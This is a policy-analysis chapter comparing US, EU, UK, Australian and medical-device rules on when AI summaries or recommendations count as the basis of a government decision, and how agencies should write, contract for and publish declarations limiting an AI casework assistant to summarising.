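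### The American "principal basis" test

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for most AI in US federal agencies. This Office of Management and Budget memorandum, usually called M-25-21, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, safety, and access to housing, credit and critical government services.

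A refused hardship grant plainly has a significant effect on someone who is behind on her rent. It is harder to say when an output is "a principal basis" for a decision, because Vought does not define the phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one. He says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and that AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result.

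The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The benefits category covers applications, decisions on them, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Other categories cover risk assessments in asylum cases and translations that directly inform an agency's decision. If the hardship scheme were a federal programme, the assistant would probably fall within the benefits category whether it summarised, recommended, drafted or acted.

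The wording of the list is slightly circular. OMB presumes that AI in these categories is high-impact if it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, but whether it does is often the point in dispute. An agency could read this as letting it decide for itself that an output is not a principal basis, and then ignore the presumption. The procedure suggests a stricter reading. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such determination and its reasons, as far as the law allows.

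### What follows from high-impact status

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it.

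Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and give users and the public a way to comment. Where appropriate, it must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal harmful decisions. The claimant would probably value this last duty most, although she may already have a right of appeal under other laws.

The agency must set dates for reassessing the system and explain how it will do so after a "significant modification". Vought counts a significant change of purpose as a modification even if the software stays the same. Adding a "likely outcome" line to the grants assistant's summaries should therefore lead to a new assessment, provided someone recognises this as a change of purpose.

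Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work, but must recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

### How the personnel office reads the test

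*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how the test applies to recruitment. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work. Human oversight alone does not exempt the system. The official's review matters because it gives the decision its own justification.

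Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so an official's approval is not enough if the AI's output is what really justifies the result. He applies this to common uses:

| What the AI produces | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Draft job description | An official independently reviews, revises and adopts it | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
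| Summary of an applicant's documents | An official reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the documents |
| Proposed rejection, with reasons | The official checks the evidence and records her own conclusion | Her reasons only restate the AI's |
| Score or ranking | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can review how the AI arrived at the score |

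Under this reading, the hardship assistant's summary would be a principal basis for a refusal if the official never opened the file. This is sensible because, although the summary contains no recommendation, it contains everything the official knew about the claim.

OPM's reading gives agencies more leeway than the memorandum requires. If a decision can have several principal bases, an official's review could be one and the AI's proposal another. An official who reads the file carefully after seeing "Proposed outcome: refuse" may have good reasons of her own and still have relied on the proposal. Kupor also wants agencies to use more AI, and opens by warning that failing to adopt it may be making their hiring slower and worse. He acknowledges that his assessments are not official OMB determinations and that Vought's memorandum prevails if the two conflict.

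His conditions are still demanding, because an official who reviews the whole application before every decision will save less time than one who reads only the summary. If an agency reports that a tool is not high-impact and has halved the time spent on each file, someone should ask how officials are still reviewing the documents.

### Proving that an official reviewed the record

Kupor relies heavily on what officials write down. A selecting official must record her own conclusion and a rationale that cites the application material it rests on. For the hardship claim, "Savings above the €2,000 limit" would not show that the official had reached her own conclusion, because it repeats the assistant's proposal. A better entry would be "Claimant says €600 is her brother's (p. 31), but no payment from him appears on the statement (p. 12)." The assistant had overlooked page 31, so the official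 must have found it herself.

Written reasons are good evidence that an official made the decision only if the official wrote them. An AI assistant that can propose a refusal can also write reasons for it, with page numbers, and an official who has stopped reading files may use them. The agency should therefore either prevent officials from using AI in the field where they enter their reasons or record when they do.

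A log of which pages an official opened, and when, can also show that she did not review the file. If she refuses a claim 90 seconds after opening a 46-page file, she has spent an average of about two seconds on each page.

Kupor also expects that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone. Asking her cannot establish this, just as the trial judge in *Loomis* could not be sure that the risk score had not changed the sentence he imposed. An agency can test this across many claims by hiding the assistant's proposals in a random sample. Suppose officials refuse 30% of 400 claims without a proposal and 38% of another 400 with one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the proposals are probably changing some decisions. The changes may be improvements, but the agency could no longer say that its officials would have reached the same results without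 the proposals.

An agency makes its determination for a whole workflow, but officials review files one at a time. If they read 40% of files, the AI output is the main justification for some decisions and not for others. Kupor does not say how many unread files would make the use high-impact. Under his model form, the agency commits to revisiting its determination if an audit shows that the review is not working as documented, but this helps only if someone carries out the audit.

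### When a score is the decision: the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public agency that wants to automate grants would normally need a law that allows it.

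In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her. It told her her score and, in broad terms, how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against the company, and OQ went to court.

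The German court asked the European judges whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The judges held that there must be a decision, that it must be based solely on automated processing, and that it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On effects, the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it counted as a decision.

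The judges also considered what would happen if they treated the score as only a "preparatory act". SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had calculated the score, because it had not made the decision. The bank would owe her an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling applies only if others draw "strongly" on the score, but the judges gave no percentage. They relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The legal position of the company that produces the score can therefore depend on how its customers use it, which the company may not be able to observe.

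Suppose a company supplies the grants agency with eligibility scores, and officials refuse nearly every claim that scores below 30. When the company gives the claimant a score of 22, it has probably made an automated decision about her, even though an official signs the refusal. If the agency runs the scoring itself, the argument about missing explanations is weaker, because one body has both the score and the power to decide. But the agency would still be making automated decisions if its officials only rubber-stamped the result.

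Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, describes an Austrian ruling on what keeps a decision from being solely automated. The court gave weight to training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. That discussion would be particularly useful in the hardship scheme, because an official who rang the claimant about her savings would hear about her brother's €600 even if the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

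### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

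Parliament also made such decisions easier to automate. An organisation may now make most of them without a person if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive information such as health data. These require explicit consent. Without it, a contract or law must call for the decision, and there must also be a substantial public interest. Many hardship claims would involve sensitive information, because people often fall behind on rent when they are ill.

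In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, explains what meaningful human involvement requires. The reviewer should understand the system and its limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority and discretion to change the result. The review must take place before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

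The ICO applies these criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If grants officers accepted 6,000 of the year's 10,000 proposed outcomes without looking at the evidence, those 6,000 claimants would be entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions. The agency would need to know which claimants they were, and it could not learn this from a declaration that "an official reviews every proposal".

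The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency. Using its predictions to decide who is seen first counts as automated decision-making if no one is meaningfully involved. An assistant that ranks hardship claims by urgency could also count, even if it never proposes a refusal, because a delayed grant may arrive too late to prevent an eviction. The ICO considers that the rules usually do not cover using AI to summarise a meeting, since this is unlikely to have a significant effect.

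This guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*), and a final version was expected later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice (Edwin Coe, *AI and recruitment*). Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

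The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An official who could have clicked "reject" but never looked at the file would count as enough human involvement under that test, but not under the one that applies to a grants agency.

Shoosmiths note that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to involve people before a decision, and that much of this incentive has now gone. That may not be entirely bad, because some agencies kept a reviewer mainly to stay outside Article 22. A claimant could be better off with an openly automated decision and a proper right to challenge it than with a reviewer who simply approves the system's output. But she would have to notice any mistake and complain, probably while also trying to keep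 her home.

### AI note-taking and the manufacturer's claims

Medical device law has long depended on a product's intended purpose. AI note-taking tools that record consultations and turn them into text have raised the question of where the law separates transcribing from summarising.

In April 2025, NHS England classed tools that go beyond transcription to summarisation as medical devices, in guidance prepared with the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), PharmiWeb reported. One argument for the distinction is that a summary leaves out some of what the doctor and patient said, which a transcript is meant to keep in full, and the next doctor may read only the summary.

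Suppliers seem to have largely ignored the distinction. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI note-taking products, but suppliers claimed that only nine were medical devices in the lowest-risk class. The researchers could confirm that six of those nine were on the MHRA's register.

Summarising alone no longer makes a tool a medical device under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, non-binding guidance from July 2026. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) quotes the agency's list of unregulated uses: transcribing, summarising clinical conversations, drafting letters, and suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review. To be unregulated, a product has to be intended solely for these uses. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that tools intended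 to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical actions automatically, are still medical devices.

Two MHRA examples show how much depends on how the manufacturer describes a tool. In one, reproduced in Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, a tool only summarises conversations and is not a medical device. In the other, the manufacturer of an identical tool advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", which the MHRA treats as a claim to a medical purpose.

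According to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summariser that also has an option to suggest diagnoses is a medical device, even if its label limits it to administrative work. A similar rule for grants would cover an assistant with a "likely outcome" button, even if nobody pressed it. The rule would be easy to enforce because an inspector could look for the button without having to study how officials work.

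The RCP, which represents physicians in the UK, has criticised the new guidance because these tools identify, interpret and prioritise information as well as transcribing it. It also considers the guidance a departure from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to register their products as devices before joining an approved list. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, regards the new guidance as a clarification of existing rules. Either way, a supplier that had to register its summariser in 2025 may not have to now. The RCP's objection is strong, since the hardship summary that omits the claimant's letter causes harm even though it recommends nothing. But device registration is a clumsy remedy for this, and the MHRA still advises users to consider what they need to do to use unregulated tools safely.

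### Informing a clinician or directing one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some of the software that advises clinicians. It revised its guidance on which software it regulates in January 2026, and two of its officials explain the revised guidance in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

Under a 2016 law, software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

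- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily use, such as symptoms, certain test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

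The FDA interprets the condition on recommendations as a limit on how specific they can be. Software may offer a list of treatments, even in order of priority, because the clinician still has to choose. Software that produces one specific diagnosis or instruction fails the condition, so an alarm that detects sepsis is a device.

Until January, the FDA described a single recommendation as a clear sign that software was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the FDA has removed that language but still says a specific output fails one of the conditions for being exempt from device rules. However, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital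 stays and previous antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to regulate it as one.

This exception makes sense for a doctor, who doesn't need a list of four bad antibiotics beside the right one. It would be risky in casework, because judging that only one option is reasonable is most of the decision. An assistant that has missed page 31 will identify refusal as the only appropriate outcome, so the exception would apply just when the software had missed the alternative.

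The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. According to Faruq and Deoras, automation bias increases in urgent situations because people cannot consider other information. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify for the exception, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. An official who has to clear 40 claims by five o'clock has the same reason to accept the system's recommendation.

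The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, so that independent review is possible. The software should also show relevant patient information, including what is unknown. These recommendations concern whether a clinician could check the software's recommendation, while OPM and the ICO care most about whether she actually does.

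### Where the tests disagree

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making prevents some disputes about whether an AI output counts as the decision. It covers systems that recommend or otherwise assist with administrative decisions as well as those that make them, so a department cannot escape the directive just by having an official confirm the result.

Elsewhere, the same assistant can meet one test but not another. In the table, "covered" means the rules for high-impact AI or automated decisions would probably apply. The last column uses the FDA's distinction, which has no legal force outside medicine.

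| How the agency uses the software | US "principal basis", as OPM reads it | GDPR Article 22 | UK rules, under the ICO's draft | Informing or directing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It summarises the claim, and the official never opens the file | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Informing |
| It proposes a refusal, and the official reads the file and writes her own reasons | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Directing |
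| It proposes a refusal, and the official accepts it unread | Covered | Covered | Covered | Directing |
| A fixed rule refuses every claim with a bank balance above €2,000, and no official is involved | Not covered, because it is not AI | Probably covered | Unclear | Directing |

US policy and data protection law disagree most sharply when an official refuses a claim after reading only an AI summary of the file. In US policy, the summary can be a principal basis for the decision because it supplies the facts that justify the refusal. Under data protection law, the first question is whether there was an automated decision. The summary reaches no conclusion about the claimant, so the official makes the decision, however badly informed she is. If the summary left out the claimant's letter, the US test comes much closer to describing what went wrong for the claimant.

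The tests also treat agreement differently. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time, and the judges took this as a sign of strong reliance. But officials may agree with a system because they checked its proposals and found them correct. If the assistant is right about 95% of claims, officials who catch every error will accept 38 of the day's 40 proposals, and officials who read nothing will accept all 40. An agency therefore cannot tell from a high agreement rate alone whether officials are checking the proposals, and has to look at what they do with the two wrong ones.

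The fixed savings rule exposes a different gap, because Vought's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour is defined only by human-written rules. The ICO draft also suggests that a system is not making its own decision if it simply applies a rule that a person set in advance. Its example is a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards, which is very different from refusing someone help with her rent, so the ICO may not apply the same reasoning to benefits. Robodebt's averaging was also a human-written rule and would probably have fallen outside Vought's definition. An agency should therefore require a declaration for any software that can settle a claim, even if it is too simple to count as AI.

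## Writing and publishing the declaration

A declaration for the grants assistant should be short enough for officials to read, probably no more than two pages. It must also be exact enough for an auditor, a new manager or a claimant to tell when the agency has departed from it.

### What to write down

The declaration should first identify the system: the kind of software, its provider, and any other program that receives its output. It then needs ten entries:

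1. The decision that the system serves
2. The permitted use or uses
3. Outputs that the system must not produce
4. The information it may read
5. The people who may use it
6. Its technical permissions
7. What a person must do before the output affects anyone
8. The owner
9. What the agency tells the people affected
10. Changes that need a new authorisation

It helps to list prohibited outputs, even though permission to summarise already excludes recommending, because staff draw the line between the two in different places. A manager who asks for the most useful documents first may believe she is asking for a better summary, and she would see the mistake faster from the words "no ranking of documents" than from a definition. It also helps to include one example of a sentence the assistant may write and one of a sentence it may not.

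The agency should list the information the assistant is permitted to use, because a system can gain influence without changing its function. If someone connects the assistant to claimants' social media accounts, it will still be summarising, but officials will start reading about claimants' holidays.

Agencies are probably most tempted to be vague about human review. "An official reviews the output" could mean she reads the whole file or only the summary. The declaration should name something she does that leaves a record, such as opening particular pages or writing her own reasons.

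The entry should name a post as the owner, not an individual, so that it stays correct when someone leaves. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance on the British government's standard format for publishing details of algorithmic tools, recommends naming someone accountable for how staff use the tool, not just for its technical delivery. For the grants assistant, this would be the head of the scheme, because the head of IT might never notice that officials had stopped reading files.

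### A complete declaration and a vague one

Suppose the agency limits the assistant to summarising. The table shows a complete declaration beside a vague one that managers would find easy to approve.

| Entry | Complete version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Casework assistant from a named supplier, running on a large language model. No other program receives its notes. | "An AI-powered casework tool" |
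| Decision | Whether to grant or refuse one hardship claim | "The hardship scheme" |
| Permitted use | Summarising: restate facts from the claim file on one page, with a page number for each. Allowed: "Claimant says €600 is her brother's (p. 31)." | "Helps officials process claims efficiently" |
| Prohibited outputs | Proposed or likely outcomes, scores, flags, rankings of claims or documents, views on a claimant's honesty, and letters. Not allowed: "Savings above limit." | "Does not make decisions" |
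| Information | The file of the open claim, and nothing else | "Relevant data" |
| Users | Trained grants officers, for claims they are deciding | "Authorised staff" |
| Permissions | Read open claim files and save notes in a holding area. No access to case records, email or payments. | "Appropriate access" |
| Human step | Before refusing a claim, the officer reads the claimant's own statements in the file and writes her reasons without AI. | "A human stays in the loop" |
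| Owner | Head of Hardship Grants, who can switch the assistant off | "The digital team" |
| Notice | The acknowledgement letter mentions the summary. Before any refusal, the claimant receives the summary and has five working days to correct it. | "See our AI policy" |
| New authorisation | Needed for any new output, information, user group, permission or connected program, and for any weaker human step. A new model or prompt needs a fresh test. The authorisation expires after 12 months. | "We review our tools regularly" |

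The vague version is easy to sign because nothing in it is false. It would arguably stay true even if the assistant began to propose refusals and officials accepted them without reading them.

The complete version has drawbacks. Managers lose a convenient way to plan the day's work, refusals take a week longer, and officials have to read the claimant's statements even when the summary looks clear. An agency that won't give its officials time to read the statements should not declare that they do. A false entry would mislead claimants, and staff would learn to ignore the rest of the document.

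The difference between the two versions matters most when people disagree about what happened.

| Later dispute | Under the vague version | Under the complete version |
|---|---|---|
| A manager adds a "likely outcome" line to every summary. | Unsettled. She can argue that it helps officials process claims. | Settled. The line is a prohibited output. |
| An official refuses a claim without opening the file. | Unsettled. She was "in the loop". | Settled. She skipped the required reading. |
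| The supplier changes the model, and the summaries get worse. | Unsettled. Nobody had to test the change. | Settled. The owner should have ordered a test first. |
| A refused claimant learns of the summary only on appeal. | Unsettled. The AI policy was on the website. | Settled. The agency should have sent it to her before refusing. |
| The summary omits the letter on page 31. The official reads the letter but overlooks the sentence about the brother. | Unsettled | Unsettled. Everyone kept to the declaration. |

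The agency also needs a standard of performance because an assistant can keep to its authorised task and still do it badly, as the wrongful refusal in the last row shows. If the agency buys the assistant, the contract can set a limit on omissions.

### Binding the supplier

Most AI systems that agencies deploy involve an outside company. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses whose origins agencies disclosed.

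The British guidance advises officials who need information from a supplier to ask their commercial contact and explain why transparency matters. If the supplier worries about trade secrets, officials can take it through the questions, which need only high-level answers. This is sensible advice once the contract is signed, but an agency that is still negotiating can make the information a condition of the purchase.

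The simplest method is to attach the declaration to the contract and have the supplier agree to:

- configure the assistant for the declared use, and keep other functions switched off until the owner approves them in writing;
- give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the built-in instructions or the connected tools, with a version for the agency to test;
- keep material omissions below an agreed rate in a test on the agency's own closed claims;
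- provide the logs and technical documents that the agency needs for its checks, including after the contract ends; and
- let the agency publish the declaration.

If the supplier added a "likely outcome" button for all its customers, officials at the grants agency would not see it under these terms unless the owner had approved it. Without these terms, the button could appear on every official's screen without that approval, and some officials would reasonably assume they were allowed to use it.

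No supplier can honestly promise that a language model will never write a recommendation, so the agency should use the contract to ask for settings, test results and a remedy if the tests go badly. The contract binds only the supplier, so an official who types "Should I refuse this claim?" breaks the agency's own rules rather than the contract. The claimant usually cannot sue under the contract because she did not sign it.

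A small agency that buys a standard office assistant may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still control its own settings and access rights. If those cannot limit the assistant to summarising, the agency should not give it access to claim files.

### What to publish

The agency could publish the whole declaration for the grants assistant, since nothing in it would help anyone to cheat. Publishing a full declaration for a fraud tool is harder, because people who know what triggers a warning may change their behaviour to avoid it. The British guidance suggests limiting the technical detail in such cases, but says it may still be safe to explain how officials use the tool in the decision. It says that publishing a record with some fields blacked out, and a short explanation, is better than publishing no record.

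Several governments already have public registers of AI. They differ in how much a reader can learn about a system's function.

| Register | What one entry covers | What it tells the public about function |
|---|---|---|
| US inventory | One use, or a whole category of common uses | The problem, the expected benefits and the outputs |
| UK records | One tool | What the tool does and how it fits into the decision process |
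| Australian statements | One agency | How the agency uses AI in general |

### The US inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields that federal agencies fill in for each use of AI. Agencies explain in their own words what problem the AI is intended to solve, what benefits they expect, and what the system's outputs are. They choose a topic area and a type of AI from a menu, and state whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. No field records whether the agency has authorised the system to summarise, recommend, draft or act. The "Authorization to Operate" field refers to a security approval, which does not limit the system to a particular function.

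For the hardship assistant, an agency could describe the problem as "Officials spend too long reading claim files" and the output as "A one-page text about each claim". Both answers would be accurate whether the page contained a summary or a proposed refusal. Agencies can be clearer, and some are. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* mentions a high-impact entry from the Department of Veterans Affairs called "Summarization of Clinical Data".

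Many uses of AI for summarising and drafting do not get their own entry. OMB lists 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, regardless of how many of its offices have them, including generating first drafts of documents, summarising the key points of a long report, and transcribing or summarising a virtual meeting or interview. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, offers a separate spreadsheet with the estimated number of licences in each category. These figures indicate roughly how many people could be drafting with AI, but not what they draft.

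An agency must still report a use individually if it is high-impact. Without this exception, a summary of an asylum interview held by video would fit the wording of the collective list. But the exception depends on someone at the agency recognising that the summary is a principal basis for the decision. If the agency believes that its officials always read the transcript, it may well conclude that the summary is not a principal basis.

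The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. News reports give different growth rates because they start from different totals for 2024. GovExec's figure of 105% starts from the 1,757 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) on 17 December 2024, when some agencies had yet to report. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the later total of 2,133, which makes the growth 69%.

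The lower rate is the better measure, but even that partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### How agencies decided what was high-impact

OMB presumes that another 110 uses are high-impact, but the agencies decided that they are not. FedScoop reports this number from the consolidated inventory, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, has the same count. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy,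 thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

Offices also apply the test differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed uses from the high-impact category when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept similar uses in the category while noting that the output was not the only basis. Brookings also found that one Justice Department office listed a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend as high-impact, while another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact.

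A field for the authorised use would have shown that both Justice Department offices were using a tool that makes recommendations. A reader could then have asked why only one office thought the recommendation mattered. The field would not have settled all of these cases, because a recommendation can carry more or less weight.

Agencies' records of safeguards are also incomplete. AI Analytics found that agencies left the appeals field blank for 317 of the 445 high-impact uses, and that only 16 had an established appeal process. These figures overstate the gaps, because OMB requires the information only for fully deployed uses and many of the 445 were still pilots or in development. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information, counting measures still "in progress" as missing.

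### Late and missing entries

An annual register can fall far behind. In January 2026, the FBI's inventory listed 50 AI uses. Later that year, the bureau's chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), and the bureau said the rest would appear in the next annual inventory. Some of the additional uses may have been new, so the January list was not necessarily wrong. But someone affected by one of them could have to wait until the following year to read about it.

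ICE took even longer to declare a translation tool for immigration interviews. The January inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed. The version published in July gave June 2025 as the date it went into use, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). For a year, people whose words the tool translated could not have learned from the inventory that ICE was using it.

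The obvious remedy is to require a system's declaration to be public before anyone can switch the system on. OMB only encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year.

### Britain's records and Australia's statements

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) comes closest to a declaration. The guidance recommends that officials start the record while designing the tool and publish it when they pilot or deploy the tool. The first part should tell an ordinary reader what the tool does, how it works and how it fits into the wider decision. But the record is meant to inform the public, not to authorise anything. If officials start using a tool differently, the department has an inaccurate record, which is less serious than having an unauthorised system.

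The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and tools that deal with the public directly. A summary can have such influence, although a department could argue otherwise, because leaving out part of a claim can harm the claimant's chances. The guidance makes a similar point about software that turns images into text. The software is probably outside the standard when it digitises an archive, but it may be covered when it reads application forms, because mistakes with some people's handwriting could affect their chances.

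Publication began slowly, and 53 of the 59 records published by May 2025 had appeared in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125 records. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept its promise to publish records, by the end of 2025, for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or tools that departments had failed to identify.

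ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, from an Australian research centre, notes that many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were missing from the register. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* currently requires organisations to publish a record or show how they plan to, but a plan is of little use to someone who wants to challenge a decision now.

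Australia's federal policy requires most agencies to publish a statement about how they use and govern AI. Each statement covers a whole agency, so it may not mention a particular system. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) looked for these statements in August 2025, six months after they became compulsory. They collected 110, but found none for another 30 bodies that the policy may cover.

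Of the 110 statements, 19 repeated or paraphrased the government's standard without adding anything of substance, and 14 did not address human oversight. Neither the policy nor the standard has any penalty for agencies that ignore it. A new version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025, but Weatherall and colleagues describe its standard for statements as substantially equivalent to the old one. They also found no central list of statements, and recommend that the Digital Transformation Agency publish one using the links that agencies are already supposed to send it.

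They also recommend that agencies report separately whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects anyone, and whether it makes decisions without human involvement. This would be a real improvement for systems that act, but less of one for systems that summarise or recommend, because an agency that trusts its reviewers might answer "no" to all three questions.

The Department of Social Services, whose lawyers had warned about Robodebt's averaging, now publishes more than many agencies. In February 2026 it expanded its statement to name its AI tools and list uses such as summarising documents, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. It also committed to having a person check every output before anyone acts on it, but it is unclear whether this includes checking a summary against the original document. The department was still planning a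 register of individual uses, and it marked most of the policy's requirements as "In development", with dates up to December 2026.

The AI policy is not law, but from 10 December 2026 Australia's Privacy Act will also require many agencies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies.

### The case against detailed declarations

OMB allows collective reporting because it considers a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf AI "impracticable". A senior OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest US agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If 10,000 people at one agency each found three uses, the agency would have 30,000 to declare. The British guidance estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once the team has the information, so the work would occupy more than 50 people for a year.

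An agency can declare a whole class of uses at once: "Staff may use the office assistant to draft internal emails and summarise published reports. Nobody may use it on a claim file." These two sentences cover thousands of uses and can fit on the assistant's opening screen. The second sentence is essential because without it officials could treat a claim file as one more document to summarise.

The burden looks quite different for a system that handles claims, where five hours of writing spread over the scheme's 10,000 claims a year comes to less than two seconds per claim. Reading claimants' statements, as required, takes far more time than the writing, but officials should be doing that anyway.

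Antony Spence, who runs IT support and innovation at Australia's Attorney-General's Department, said that strict rules for AI "age out too quickly" and that his department cannot keep up with them, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. The department instead borrowed the idea of "guardrails" from privacy law. Staff get simple guidance to apply to their own work, and they must verify what the tools produce and take responsibility for the result.

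Rules that name products or depend on what a model can currently do go out of date quickly. A ban on a particular chatbot may be obsolete within months. Limits on what the system may do last longer. "Do not propose an outcome" will mean the same thing when the agency replaces its model, and the stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000 still fit an assistant built on a language model. The agency can put the parts that change often, such as the model version, the prompt and the latest test results, in an annex that the owner updates after each test.

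Spence's department also has firm limits. He said it issues no final text straight from AI, makes no automated decisions, and records where and how staff use the tools. General guidance works well for people trying out a tool on their own work, but less well for a grants officer who wants to know if she may ask for a likely outcome, because "verify the output" leaves her to decide that herself.

### Matching the duties to the stakes

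The best answer to both objections is to require more detail where mistakes would do more harm. An assistant that books staff meetings needs one line in a shared list, a general office assistant needs a class declaration with clear exclusions, and an assistant that handles claims needs the full document.

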